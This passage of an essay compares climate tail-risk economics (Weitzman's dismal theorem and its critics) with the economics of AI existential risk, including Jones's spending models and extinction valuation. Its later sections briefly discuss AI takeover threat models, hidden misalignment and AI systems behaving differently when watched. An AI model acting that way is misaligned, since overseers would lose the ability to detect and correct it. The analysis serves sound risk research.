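| Warming at which the cap applies | Consumption left | Most an extra unit can be worth | Expected value, thin tail | Expected value, fat tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5°C | 17% | 36 | 10.4 | 7.9 |
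| 10°C | 9% | 121 | 12.6 | 12.8 |
| 15°C | 6% | 256 | 13.0 | 17.0 |
| 99°C | 1% | 10,000 | 13.0 | 62.6 |
| 999°C | 0.1% | 1,000,000 | 13.0 | 298 |
| No cap | – | Unlimited | 13.0 | Infinite |

If the cap applies at any temperature below about 10°C, the thin-tailed exponential curve gives the higher value and so justifies more spending on cutting emissions. It puts more probability on moderately bad outcomes than the Pareto curve does (a 22 percent chance of 3°C or more, against 16 percent), and the cap removes most of the extra weight that the Pareto curve gives to the worst ones. Pindyck also let the value of a unit jump to three times its normal level at the cap, as it might if a catastrophe also took the lives of future generations. The exponential curve then gives the higher value only for caps up to 6°C.

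The last column of the table supports Weitzman's warning that the answer depends on where economists set the cap. The expected value rises from 12.8 to 298 as the cap falls from 9 percent of today's consumption to 0.1 percent. But the two lowest caps correspond to warming of 99 and 999°C, which nobody expects, so the expected values at those caps reflect the assumed curves and have little to do with the climate.

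Millner shows that a smoother change to the utility function also works. He adds a constant, ν, to consumption, so that people with nothing behave as if they had a little, and the value of an extra unit at zero consumption is finite. In his example with η = 4, the price of a sure future unit of consumption changes by a factor of about 100 million as ν goes from 0.001 to 1, which is the fragility Weitzman described. Above 1, the price hardly depends on ν.

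Millner adds that whenever utility has a lower and an upper limit, sufficiently rare events cannot change which of two policies is better. He concludes that the dismal theorem does not matter for choosing between policies. This does rule out the infinite result, but a rare event may still not be rare enough to ignore. Suppose two policies differ by one unit of expected utility, and the best and worst possible outcomes differ by 1,000 units. Changing what happens in an event of probability q can shift each policy's expected utility by at most 1,000q, and so the difference between them by at most 2,000q. The ranking is therefore guaranteed to hold only if the event's probability is below 1 in 2,000, and Weitzman's half-percent chance of ruin could still reverse it.

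A further difficulty is that average utility across society can be infinitely negative even if every individual's utility would stay finite at zero consumption. Millner imagines people whose utility is −(ν + c)^(−φ), where c is consumption relative to today's level and a larger φ means greater fear of ruin. He lets φ vary across the population without an upper limit. If, for example, ν = 0.1 and the number of people with a given φ falls off roughly as e^(−φ), average utility becomes infinitely negative once consumption drops below about 27 percent of today's level, because the most fearful people's losses grow faster than their numbers shrink. It seems unreasonable to let a vanishingly small minority decide the matter, and Millner accepts that one could reject the assumptions. Still, his example weakens Nordhaus's argument that society must place a modest value on avoiding catastrophe, given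 how little governments spend on asteroid defence.

### How fat would the tail have to be?

Nordhaus also examined how fat a tail has to be for the result to hold. Let the probability density of a very low consumption level c be proportional to c^k, so that a smaller k means a fatter tail. An extra unit of consumption is worth c^(−η), where η measures risk aversion. Multiplying the two gives c^(k − η), and the sum of this product down to zero consumption is finite only if η is less than 1 + k. The theorem therefore applies, in Nordhaus's terms, only when risk aversion exceeds one plus the Pareto parameter k.

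The boundary case gives an infinite result, which the 2010 draft gets wrong. Its example of a harmless case has η = 2.5 and k = 1.5, and it describes both expected utility and expected marginal utility (the expected value of an extra unit of consumption) as bounded. Expected marginal utility is unbounded here, because the product is 1/c, and adding that up from some low level c₀ to today's level of 1 gives ln(1/c₀), which grows without limit as c₀ approaches zero. The growth is extremely slow. The total is 4.6 if the analyst stops at 1 percent of today's consumption, 9.2 at 0.01 percent and 13.8 at 0.0001 percent. A result can therefore be infinite in principle and still be modest at any level of consumption on which people could survive.

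Nordhaus estimated the tail from economic history. He collected output per person for 188 countries from 1950 to 2007 and found that it fell by at least 15 percent in 11 percent of ten-year periods, and by more than 50 percent in 1.1 percent. He also used a study of 24 relatively developed countries over the past century. His estimate came from the slope of the cumulative distribution, which gives the chance of falling below a level c. If the density is proportional to c^k, that chance is proportional to c^(k + 1), so the slope is already k + 1. The draft adds one again, which sets the threshold for risk aversion too high.

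| Sample | Estimated slope (standard error) | Threshold for η in the draft | Corrected threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten-year declines above about 15% | 4.22 (0.16) | 5.22 | 4.22 |
| Ten-year declines above 70% | 2.36 (0.75) | 3.36 | 2.36 |
| 30 largest declines over 5 to 25 years | 2.31 (0.43) | 3.31 | 2.31 |
| 50 largest declines, developed countries | 3.87 (0.55) | 4.87 | 3.87 |

Nordhaus concluded from a typical estimate of 3 that risk aversion (η) would have to be at least 4 for the answer to be infinite, which he thought was higher than economists normally observe. The corrected minimum is 3. Pindyck gives 1.5 to 4 as the range in macroeconomics and finance, so the upper part of that range now gives an infinite answer. Every sample still gives a finite answer at η = 2, the value Weitzman found plausible, but the two samples of the worst disasters do not at η = 2.5.

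We have the least data on the worst disasters. Nordhaus notes that the far end of the tail in his data consists entirely of observations from Liberia, and that his standard errors are too small because his periods overlap. A country that collapses can also trade with the rest of the world and receive aid from it, which would not be possible if the whole world collapsed.

Nordhaus and Weitzman assumed different kinds of tail, so even a perfect estimate from these data would not settle the argument. Nordhaus applied the power law to consumption, while Weitzman applied it to the logarithm of consumption. If the exponent is 3 in both cases, a fall to 1 percent of today's consumption is 1,000 times rarer than a fall to 10 percent under Nordhaus's assumption, but only 8 times rarer under Weitzman's, because the logarithm only doubles. Under Weitzman's assumption, any degree of risk aversion makes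 the price infinite. Nordhaus acknowledged the difference. Few economies have fallen far enough to show which assumption is right.

Nordhaus also questioned where Weitzman's tail came from. Scientists rarely start from ignorance and learn only from repeated samples. They use physical principles, which might supply an upper limit on climate sensitivity. Nordhaus estimated such a limit by comparing temperature and carbon dioxide in 400,000 years of Antarctic ice-core data. Because warming also releases carbon dioxide, this comparison overstates climate sensitivity. It gave about 11°C per doubling of carbon dioxide after a correction for the stronger warming near the poles, and he proposed cutting off the distribution at about 12°C. Weitzman replied that even if temperature had a ceiling, the limit on the loss of welfare would still be high, since the worst case might be the end of civilisation.

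Millner thinks the weakest point is the claim that climate sensitivity sets the spread of future consumption in the way Weitzman's formula requires. He sees no good argument for this claim beyond simplicity and familiarity. He also says the forecast would have a thin tail if ignorance were represented by the principle of maximum entropy, a common alternative under which the starting belief about the spread s falls exponentially. In the bell-curve version of Weitzman's model, however, the tail would then fall roughly as e^(−x^(2/3)), where x is the distance below the mean. This is faster than any power law but slower than exponentially, so the price of a sure unit is still infinite. A finite price requires a starting belief that falls faster than exponentially as s grows.

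*Why extremely unlikely climate events matter* (Quiggin, 2018) attributes around half or more of the expected welfare loss from climate change to outcomes that the IPCC would call extremely unlikely, meaning a probability of 5 percent or less. This is what Nordhaus called weak tail dominance, in which the tail matters a great deal but the expected loss remains finite. Quiggin also points out that most of the risks people insure against, such as car crashes, are extremely unlikely by the same definition.

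### What can a policy buy?

The infinite price in Weitzman's result is for the first sure unit of future consumption. John Horowitz and Andreas Lange pointed out that we can infer very little from it about how many units to buy. A glass of water may be priceless to someone dying of thirst, but that doesn't mean they should spend everything they own on water.

Karp (2009), in *Sacrifice, Discounting and Climate Policy*, illustrates the point with an example in which consumption a century from now has a 95 percent chance of equaling today's and a 5 percent chance of being zero. People today can set aside a share of their consumption that is certain to reach the future. With η = 2, the first unit they set aside is infinitely valuable, because it might be all that people have then, but once they have set something aside, the next unit is worth much less. The best share to set aside is 13 percent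 if people discount future welfare by 1 percent a year, and 21 percent if they discount it by 0.1 percent.

The same formula gives sensible answers for rarer disasters, even though the first unit is still infinitely valuable. At a discount rate of 1 percent, the best share is about 0.75 percent of consumption when the chance of ruin is 1 in 10,000, and about 0.08 percent when it is 1 in a million. Karp also uses the example to argue against Weitzman's view that catastrophe makes discounting secondary. When the discount rate is above about 0.74 percent, changing it by a given proportion affects the best share more than changing the probability of ruin by the same proportion.

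Millner accepts the mathematics but denies that anyone can make such a transfer. Carbon dioxide stays in the air so long that catastrophe remains possible under a wide range of policies, and whatever people set aside might be lost along with everything else. If Karp's example includes even a one-in-a-million chance that the savings disappear in the disaster, consumption could still be zero. With η = 2, every policy then has an expected utility of minus infinity, and the model cannot be used to choose the best one. *Cost–benefit analysis under uncertainty* (2014), the published version of Horowitz and Lange's argument, limits their finite answer to situations where Weitzman's pricing formula applies. More generally, they say, an analyst has to consider how well an investment pays off in the futures where people need it most.

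Millner's own extension allows for a policy that makes extreme warming less likely without eliminating it. It uses four quantities:

- a is the share of today's consumption spent on cutting emissions.
- g is the rate at which extreme temperatures become rarer. At high temperatures T, their probability density falls as T^(−g), and g may increase with a.
- γ is the steepness of the damage function. At high temperatures, consumption falls as T^(−γ).
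- η is relative risk aversion, as before.

Expected welfare, and the benefit of spending a little more, are finite only if

g > 1 + γ(η − 1)

To see why, suppose η = 2 and γ = 2. Doubling an already extreme temperature divides consumption by four, which quadruples the welfare loss. The chance of exceeding a given temperature must therefore fall by more than a factor of four with each doubling. That chance falls as T^(−(g − 1)), so g must exceed 3.

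Roe and Baker's distribution for climate sensitivity has g = 2, so the chance of exceeding a given temperature only halves when that temperature doubles. With γ = 2, the value in Nordhaus's DICE model, the condition becomes 2 > 1 + 2(η − 1), which holds only if η is below 1.5. Weitzman later suggested a steeper damage function with γ of about 6.7, which lowers that limit to about 1.15. At η = 2, this steeper function would require g to be above 7.7, so the chance would have to fall more than 100-fold with each doubling of temperature.

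Evidence from mild warming gives little help in choosing between these damage functions. Roe and Bauman (2012) write out both formulas in *Climate sensitivity*, and each implies a loss of about 1 percent of consumption at 2°C of warming. At 6°C, the flatter curve implies a loss of 8 percent and the steeper one 50 percent. At 12°C, the losses are 26 and 99 percent. Weitzman had complained that economists chose the flatter curve because they were used to it.

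Policy enters the model through g. If a high enough level of spending makes g large enough to satisfy the condition, the best policy must spend at least that much. If no level of spending does, welfare is infinitely bad under every policy. Millner thinks nobody can rule out this last case under the standard assumptions. That is a good reason to doubt the assumptions, since a model in which every policy is infinitely bad gives no basis for choosing among them.

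### How soon could extreme warming arrive?

Climate sensitivity is how much the Earth warms once it has fully adjusted, and a very sensitive planet adjusts very slowly. Strong feedbacks retain heat that would otherwise escape to space, and the deep ocean must absorb much of it before the surface reaches its final temperature. Roe and Bauman explain that the adjustment time increases with the square of climate sensitivity. If a planet with a sensitivity of 1.5°C takes 50 years to complete about 63 percent of its warming, one with a sensitivity of 15°C takes 5,000 years.

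Millner gives a simple formula for the warming t years after a sudden doubling of carbon dioxide:

T(t) = S × [1 − e^(−K√t/S)]

S is the sensitivity and K is a constant. Warming after t years, T(t), stays below K√t however large S is. If K matches the 50-year example, warming after 200 years is 1.9°C for a sensitivity of 3°C, 2.7°C for 15°C, and 3.0°C for an infinite sensitivity. So the distribution of long-run warming can have a fat tail even though warming by any particular date has a firm upper limit.

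Roe and Bauman's fuller climate model warms faster, but its most extreme case still takes about 250 years to reach 6°C after a doubling of carbon dioxide. Assuming that economic growth of 2 percent a year makes future generations much richer, they calculated that people should pay less than 1 percent of consumption to avoid this warming, even with the steeper damage function. The growth assumption matters because, combined with η = 3, it means discounting future losses by 6 percent a year. On his website, Bauman repeats the paper's conclusion that the pressing questions are what 3 to 6°C of warming would do and how far growth can cushion the effects, not how likely 10 or 20°C is.

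A limit on temperature limits damage only if some consumption remains at that temperature. Most damage functions leave people with some consumption however hot it gets, and Millner remarks that this is true even at an average temperature equal to the boiling point of blood. He proposes instead that consumption reaches zero at some finite temperature. Because the temperature limit, K√t, grows indefinitely, that temperature has a positive probability after some date. Expected welfare is then minus infinity for any η of 1 or more, and the dismal theorem holds again.

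This revival depends heavily on the utility function, though. Suppose nothing survives 12°C of warming. With the value of K above, no sensitivity could produce that much warming in less than 3,200 years. If extinction is a very large but finite loss, discounting by 1 percent a year reduces it over that period by a factor of nearly 10^14. If the loss is infinite, no discount rate reduces it, so the delay makes no difference.

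Slow warming should also give people time to learn how sensitive the planet is and change course. Weitzman doubted that late corrections would work, because he knew of no technology that could quickly remove carbon dioxide from the air on a large scale.

### What have researchers learned about climate sensitivity since 2009?

The usual range for climate sensitivity hardly changed for decades. The US National Research Council's Charney report put it at 1.5 to 4.5°C in 1979, and the IPCC put it at 2 to 4.5°C in 2007. Heal and Millner (2014), in *Uncertainty and Decision Making in Climate Change Economics*, expected little improvement. They noted that much of the disagreement between studies was in the upper tail, and that scientists could not simply pool the results because the climate models share features and data.

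Scientists later narrowed the estimates of climate sensitivity. In 2020 Steven Sherwood and colleagues combined evidence from the physics of individual feedbacks, the warming since the nineteenth century, and ancient climates. They found a two-in-three chance that the sensitivity is between 2.6 and 3.9°C. In 2021 the IPCC's sixth assessment report gave a best estimate of 3°C, a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C and a very likely range of 2 to 5°C, though the IPCC had only medium confidence in the upper end.

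Nordhaus had asked for roughly this. He had criticised Weitzman for averaging the upper limits of 22 studies, because that gives a weak study as much influence as a strong one. He wanted Weitzman to combine the underlying evidence first. Weitzman answered that the studies were rival models, not repeated measurements of the same thing, and that a 2 percent chance of exceeding 6.4°C would disturb him nearly as much as a 5 percent chance.

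The new range roughly fits a bell curve for the feedback gain with a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.097. That curve gives a median sensitivity of 3°C, with a 5 percent chance of more than 5°C and a 5 percent chance of less than 2.1°C, which is close to the panel's lower figure. The chance of a sensitivity above 10°C is roughly 1 in 500, whereas Weitzman put it at 1 in 100. His correction for carbon released by warming soils would raise the sensitivity that has a 5 percent chance of being exceeded from 5°C to 6.9°C. He started from 7°C and got 11.5°C. The bell curve still allows a gain close to one, so the tail is still fat and the theorem still applies. But for anyone who puts a finite value on the worst case, the expected loss from extreme warming is much smaller than it appeared in 2009.

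Recent work suggests that the rest of the tail will be harder to remove. *Learning Climate Sensitivity from Future Observations, Fast and Slow* (2025) simulates what scientists could infer from future measurements of surface temperature and ocean heat. They may be able to establish a low sensitivity by the end of the century, but another 80 years of observations would not be enough to estimate a high one efficiently. Zhao and Zhang (2026), in *Finite-Response Complementarity in Fluctuation Constraints on Climate Sensitivity*, combined the size and persistence of past temperature swings with the way climate models respond to added carbon dioxide. Their estimate is centred on 3.0°C, the same as the IPCC's best estimate in 2007, so the centre of the distribution has been stable for a long time.

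### Four questions for any argument about catastrophe

*The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (Nordhaus 2011), the published version of Nordhaus's critique, concludes that no universal rule can determine when to use cost-benefit analysis. But the dispute suggests four questions to ask about any supposed catastrophe.

1. *How uncertain is the amplifier?* The effect of a feedback gain depends on how close it is to one, so an analyst needs evidence about high values in particular. That evidence can be impossible to get directly. Heal and Millner point out that the decisive test of a climate model would require an exact copy of the Earth.

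2. *How steeply does harm rise?* The answer depends partly on whether people can compensate for the harm with other goods. In the usual climate models, a richer society can make up for a hotter world by consuming more. Weitzman reports that if heat instead reduces welfare directly, the best policy cuts emissions much more sharply, even with no uncertainty at all.

3. *How bad is the worst case?* An analyst has to give it a value and say what that value counts. Weitzman's formula follows the welfare of the average person, so it rates one miserable survivor the same as a billion equally miserable ones. Millner prefers to multiply the number of people by the amount by which their average welfare exceeds a fixed level. This reduces the weight of a catastrophe that leaves few people alive.

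4. *What would action change?* Expected losses can be enormous even when they make no difference to what people should do. Nordhaus gives the example of asteroids so large that no policy could stop them, which are irrelevant to the choice of policy however much harm they would do. Several dangers may also compete for the same money. Pindyck imagines twelve possible catastrophes, each of which would justify spending 10 percent of output if it were the only one. Together they would require 120 percent, so people would have to spend less on each.

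## Does the AI argument need a fat tail, or only a probability and a stake?

Weitzman's theorem compares how fast outcomes get worse with how fast they get rarer, so it needs a continuous scale on which things can always get worse.

A simpler kind of argument multiplies the probability of one terrible outcome by a finite value for the loss. Weitzman's example of a half-percent chance of ruin was of this kind. In such an argument, the shape of the tail matters only because it helps determine the probability. In Pindyck's comparison of two warming curves, the fat-tailed one gave a 4.1 percent chance of 10°C or more. A thin-tailed exponential curve with a mean of 3.1°C gives the same chance. If all warming of 10°C or more is equally ruinous, the two curves imply the same expected loss from ruin.

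Pindyck said that this simpler argument was enough for climate policy. He wrote that justifying "climate insurance" takes only a significant probability of catastrophe, which can be small, and a large benefit from averting it. Economists can skip the debate about utility functions if warming above 10°C is not too improbable and everyone agrees it would be catastrophic. He added that the insurance must still be worth its cost, and that nobody knew whether the chance of 10°C was below 1 percent or above 4 percent.

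Most arguments about AI need only a probability and a stake. Carlsmith's six premises lead to one outcome, permanent disempowerment, and the four subclaims of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lead to extinction. Even slow routes usually have a single endpoint. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) models a world in which the side effects of AI-driven growth gradually raise the yearly chance of extinction, but the stake is still human survival.

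So the AI argument depends on how probable the outcome is, how bad it would be, and how much anyone can do about it. It does not rely on the dismal theorem, and objections to infinite expected losses do not apply to it.

### How much is it worth spending to reduce the risk?

The Stanford economist Charles Jones does this calculation with ordinary economic values in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He starts from the Covid-19 pandemic. The United States gave up about 4 percent of its gross domestic product (GDP), mostly because people stayed at home, in response to a disease with a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large. Jones doesn't claim that 4 percent was the right amount. In 2020 he and two colleagues estimated that people would give up 28 percent of a year's GDP to avoid a pandemic that killed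 0.44 percent of them.

American agencies value a statistical life at about $10 million. At that price, removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than the GDP per person of $85,000. Spread over 20 years, it comes to between 5 and 6 percent of GDP a year. But this is what people would pay to remove the whole risk, and safety spending might remove only part of it.

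Jones therefore models a person who chooses what share of income, s, to spend on safety each year for T years. The person maximizes

u(1 − s) + [1 − δ(s)] × βV

The first term is the utility of the income that remains. The second is the chance of surviving multiplied by V, the utility of the rest of the person's life, with a discount β for delay. The chance of extinction, δ(s), falls as spending rises:

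δ(s) = δ₀ × [1 − φ + φ × (1 − ξ)^(Ts)]

Jones's baseline values are:

- δ₀, the risk without any spending, is 1 percent.
- φ, the share of the risk that money can remove, is one half.
- ξ, the share of the removable risk that a full year's GDP would eliminate, is also one half.
- T is 10 years.
- A life is worth 180 years of average consumption, and relative risk aversion is 2.
- Future generations count for nothing.

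With these values, Jones finds it best to spend 15.8 percent of GDP a year, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. When he varies the assumptions one at a time, the best share never falls below 5 percent. He then runs the model 10 million times, drawing values at random, including a risk anywhere from 0 to 2 percent and a life worth anywhere from $5 million to $15 million. The best share averages 8.1 percent of GDP. It is at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the runs and zero in 33 percent. If the risk can be as high as 10 percent, the average rises to 20.7 percent. Jones concludes that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year is usually justified, even for people who care only about those now alive.

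Jones's own value of life implies that these figures, from a March 2025 draft, are too high. Spending 15.8 percent of income for ten years costs 1.58 years of consumption, or about $88,000 per person, and lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point. Jones values a life ten years from now at $7.5 million, because people will have fewer years left by then. The reduction is therefore worth only about $25,000.

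The discrepancy arises because the model counts income in ten-year blocks but the value of a life in single years. A life worth 180 years of consumption should count as 18 blocks, but the model uses 180. Correcting this has the same effect as dividing the risk by ten.

| Risk without spending | Best share of GDP, Jones's formula | Best share with consistent units |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8.3% | 0 |
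| 1% | 15.8% | 0 |
| 2% | 23.2% | 0 |
| 5% | 32.6% | 8.3% |
| 10% | 39.5% | 15.8% |
| 1%, plus a future generation as large as today's population | 29.5% | 4.9% |

With consistent units, spending becomes worthwhile only when the risk exceeds about 2.4 percent. Some spending would then be worthwhile in roughly 15 percent of the random runs, or in about half of them if the risk can be as high as 10 percent. Jones's conclusion therefore holds only with a higher risk than his baseline, some concern for future generations, or more effective spending.

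His assumption about how much spending reduces the risk may well be his weakest. In the model, the first $190 billion, about 1 percent of a year's consumption in the United States, lowers the probability of extinction by only about 1 in 29,000. It would pay for itself if it lowered the probability by 1 in 12,000. The first money spent on a neglected problem often does much more good than later money, and this problem was neglected. An estimate that Growiec and Prettner cite puts worldwide spending on reducing catastrophic AI risks at about $50 million in 2020. Nobody has good evidence on what another $190 billion would achieve.

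### What asteroid defence suggests about willingness to pay

The economist Judith Chevalier, who discussed Jones's paper at a conference, agrees that society should invest much more in reducing AI risk but has doubts about his benchmarks. In *Existential AI risk*, Chevalier (2025) points out that he values the end of humanity as the sum of all the individual deaths, and people may not see it that way. She also notes that a country that spends money on vaccines can give them to its own citizens first, whereas a country that prevents extinction protects everyone, including those who paid nothing.

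Asteroid defence has both features, so she works out the value of life implied by spending on it. She puts the yearly chance of an asteroid devastating all or much of the United States at about 2.4 in a million. If American programmes have halved that chance, they have reduced the risk over ten years by 1.2 in 100,000, equivalent to saving about 4,000 lives in a population of 340 million. The programmes cost about $3 billion, or roughly $750,000 per life, a tenth of Jones's figure of $7.5 million. The low spending doesn't seem to reflect public indifference, since 60 percent of Americans in a 2023 survey thought asteroid defence should be a top priority for NASA. Europe spends about half as much per person as the United States, and other countries spend almost nothing.

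This is evidence about what governments do, and they may be spending too little. Chevalier suggests that the public may find it hard to judge small probabilities, and an AI risk that experts dispute would be harder still. She also expects more free-riding with AI than with asteroids. Other countries can benefit from safety research that rich countries pay for without contributing. If rich countries restrict their own AI development, others may speed up theirs to take the profits, which could offset some of the reduction in risk.

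### When is faster growth worth a risk of extinction?

In his spending model, Jones assumes that people will build advanced AI in any case. In an earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), he asks whether they should use it at all. If AI raises economic growth to 10 percent a year but carries a 1 percent chance of extinction for each year of use, continuing for another year is worthwhile as long as a year of life is worth less than 10 times a year's consumption, which is the growth rate divided by the risk. Jones values a year of life in the United States at about six times a year's consumption, below that threshold.

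The multiple rises as people get richer, at a rate that depends on relative risk aversion, η. If η = 1, the multiple reaches 10 only when consumption is 55 times today's, so society should use the AI for 40 years and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction over that period. If η = 2, it reaches 10 when consumption is 57 percent above today's, so society should stop after four and a half years, with a total extinction risk of 4 percent. If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1, society should not start at all under either value of η, because the growth rate divided by the risk is only 5.

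A second version replaces the yearly risk with a single gamble at the start. The table gives the highest chance of extinction worth accepting, depending on what AI delivers if all goes well. Halving mortality raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| Relative risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the mortality | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the mortality |
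|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

When η = 2, even infinite consumption justifies only a small risk, because a year's utility in the model is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption relative to today's. This utility is 6 now and can never exceed 7, so unlimited wealth adds at most one sixth to the value of a year. Longer lives add more years, and the number of years has no such limit.

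The utility function that caused problems in climate economics causes a different one for AI. When η is above 1, utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero, but it has an upper limit as consumption grows. When η is below 1, utility has a lower limit but no upper limit. When η is exactly 1, it has neither. Weitzman's critics therefore wanted to cap the value of avoiding ruin, while anyone weighing a gamble on AI has to decide whether to cap the value of abundance. Without that cap, the model implies that infinite consumption is worth any risk short of certain extinction, a result Jones calls unappealing.

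Growiec and Prettner find that society should tolerate much less risk. With growth of 30 percent, a discount rate of 3 percent and η = 1.5, the highest acceptable chance of immediate extinction is 0.28 percent. With η = 1, the limit is 45 percent.

The lower figure depends heavily on how Growiec and Prettner compare life with death. They give death the same utility as bare subsistence, and their results imply that current consumption is about 47,000 times subsistence. People would then have more than 99 percent of the utility that consumption could ever provide, so they would have almost nothing to gain by taking the risk. If subsistence were 1 percent of current consumption instead, the same calculation would give a limit of 6.2 percent. Growiec and Prettner also warn that the real decision may fall to a few political leaders and heads of AI companies, who may be unusually willing to take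 risks.

### Is extinction worse than the death of nearly everyone?

In these calculations, a 10 percent chance that everybody dies is as bad as the certain death of 10 percent of the population, because each person has a one-in-ten chance of dying either way. Jones notes that many people would not treat the two as equal.

The philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) contains the best-known argument on this point. Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. He expected most people to think the difference between peace and the first war is greater than the difference between the two wars. He believed the second difference is much greater, because the survivors of the first war could rebuild, and civilisation might last for a very long time.

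With a world population of 8 billion, the first war kills 7.92 billion people and the second kills all 8 billion, or 80 million more. Whether those last 80 million deaths matter more than all the rest depends on the value of people who do not yet exist. Andrew Leigh, an economist and politician, explains the disagreement in his lecture *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026). On what Parfit called the total view, more happy lives make the world better, so extinction also destroys the value of all the good lives that would have followed. On a strict person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody, and people who never exist are not harmed. Leigh grants that the total view has difficulties but finds it hard to believe that additional good lives have no value.

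A valuation that counts only deaths among people alive today can justify a lot of spending on AI safety, but it gives little reason to distinguish existential risks from other risks. It treats the death of 99 percent of humanity as 99 percent as bad as extinction, whether or not the survivors recover, and it counts permanent disempowerment in which nobody dies as no loss at all. To treat these outcomes as existential, one has to value either future people or something other than lives, such as humanity's control over its own affairs. Parfit's comparison also assumes that the survivors recover. If they never could, the war that kills 99 percent would be an existential catastrophe too.

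How much the future counts also depends on the discount rate. If 100 million people are born every year, 100 trillion will be born over the next million years. But if each life counts for 1 percent less with every year of delay, all those births together count for only 10 billion lives, slightly more than the current population. At 5 percent, they count for 2 billion. Leigh objects to using such rates for lives, because at 5 percent one person today outweighs 8 billion people five centuries from now.

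A less controversial reason to discount future lives is that humanity might die out from another cause before those people are born. Growiec and Prettner show that a constant yearly risk of such extinction has the same effect as a higher discount rate. If the risk is 0.1 percent a year, even someone who values every life equally would count about 100 billion expected future births. A much larger figure requires confidence that humanity will become much safer.

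Placing almost unlimited value on the future can also justify reckless choices. When Jones lowers the discount rate nearly to zero, even infinite consumption is not worth any risk of extinction, because so much future is at stake. But if AI also halves mortality, he finds that society should accept an extinction risk of more than 90 percent. In his model, lower mortality makes the population grow faster forever, and with so little discounting, that extra growth outweighs nearly everything else. In a variant with a constant number of births, the highest acceptable risk is 50 percent.

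### Do small probabilities prove too much?

Multiplying a small probability by a huge loss may seem to justify spending on any disaster somebody can imagine. The blog Conversable Economist (2013) raised this worry about climate policy, noting that many sequences of events are improbable but potentially catastrophic. Whether the objection is good depends on how large the stake is.

If each of 340 million American lives is valued at $7.5 million, removing a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction would be worth about $2.6 million to the United States, too little to distort its budget. But if 100 trillion future lives count equally, the same risk means an expected loss of 100,000 lives, worth $750 billion at the same value per life. The objection is therefore strong against arguments that rely on a vast, undiscounted future, but weak against those that count only people now alive. Jones finds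 that the best amount to spend is zero when the risk is 0.1 percent, so his calculation does not justify spending on every imaginable danger.

Supporters of the AI argument can also reply that the probabilities they cite are not tiny. Carlsmith's estimate is above 10 percent, and surveys of AI researchers have produced similar averages. If those numbers are roughly right, AI risk belongs with the dangers that people ordinarily insure against.

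This is a good answer to the charge that the risk is too small to consider, but it does not justify every proposed remedy. The case for an action depends on how much the action changes the probability. A single research grant might reduce a 10 percent risk by only one part in a billion, in which case an argument for the grant based on trillions of future lives is open to the same objection. National regulation might have a much larger effect.

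The reply also assumes that the estimates are informative. Weitzman called the probability of a climate collapse "non-negligible" while admitting that it was not objectively knowable. An AI estimate built from a chain of judgements could be wrong by a factor of ten or more, and at Jones's value of life, an error that large could easily determine whether a costly policy seems worthwhile.

### Where the climate comparison breaks down

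Each additional degree of warming does more damage. AI might instead produce a few distinct outcomes, such as humans keeping control or losing it for good. If everyone dies, a fat tail can't add more deaths. Fat tails could still matter earlier in the argument by raising the probability of the terrible outcome, for example if nobody can rule out extremely fast growth in AI capabilities.

Physics also helps much less with AI than with the climate, where the oceans limit how fast warming can happen. Growiec and Prettner mention physical constraints on AI, such as energy supply, cooling and the difficulty of making chips smaller. These could slow AI's progress, but they do not show how capable a system would have to be to take power from people, or whether it would try.

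In Weitzman's formula, each new observation is information about one fixed process. That is a poor assumption for AI if companies and AI systems change their behaviour in response to what observers find. The climate does not react to being measured, but a capable AI system might behave differently when it expects people to be watching. AI companies also respond to their competitors. Leigh points out that they profit from making AI more capable, while much of the benefit of making it safe goes to others, so the balance between danger and defence depends partly on their incentives.

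Finally, AI has a long good tail as well as a bad one. Cutting emissions costs money, but nobody thinks it means giving up a chance to double life expectancy or raise economic growth to 30 percent a year. Jones observes that the AI most likely to bring enormous benefits is also the AI most likely to threaten humanity, so refusing to build it would avoid the danger but also forgo the benefits. Someone who takes an unproven chance of extinction seriously should therefore take an unproven chance of much longer lives just as seriously. The choice is less stark if researchers can use a delay to lower the risk, because most of the benefits would still be available later, though not to people who die in the meantime.

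## How fast and how far must AI capability grow?

The likelihood of an AI catastrophe depends partly on the speed, ceiling and concentration of growth in AI capability. Speed is how quickly AI improves, which determines whether people have time to notice and correct a problem. The ceiling is how far above human ability AI eventually gets. Concentration is how far one system or developer pulls ahead of the rest. Speed and ceiling can vary independently. AI might improve very quickly and then stall near the level of the best human experts, or it might improve slowly for fifty years and end up far beyond them.

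Yudkowsky and Soares's argument depends on AI capability growing far enough to produce a superintelligence that can overpower humanity. Fast growth would strengthen the argument, but slow growth would be enough if the misalignment stayed hidden throughout.

Carlsmith's argument works even if AI capability peaks at a lower level. The systems only have to outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, and many copies could make up for a modest advantage. But people have more opportunity to respond to less powerful systems, so his argument needs a reason why the response would fail or come too late. Rapid growth is one such reason. The argument doesn't require a single dominant system, since premise 5 is about the combined power-seeking of all systems. Rival AI systems might keep one another in check, but they would offer little protection if developers had trained them in similar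 ways and they failed in similar ways. Slow routes to catastrophe don't require rapid growth.

The speed of growth also affects how concentrated power becomes. Suppose one developer is six months ahead of its nearest rival. If capability doubles once a year on some scale, the leader's systems are about 1.4 times as capable as the rival's. If it doubles every month, they are 64 times as capable. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) warn that small differences in technical skill between companies could become large differences in power. A low ceiling on capability would reduce concentration, because rivals could catch up once the leader had little left to gain.

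### How AI could speed up its own improvement

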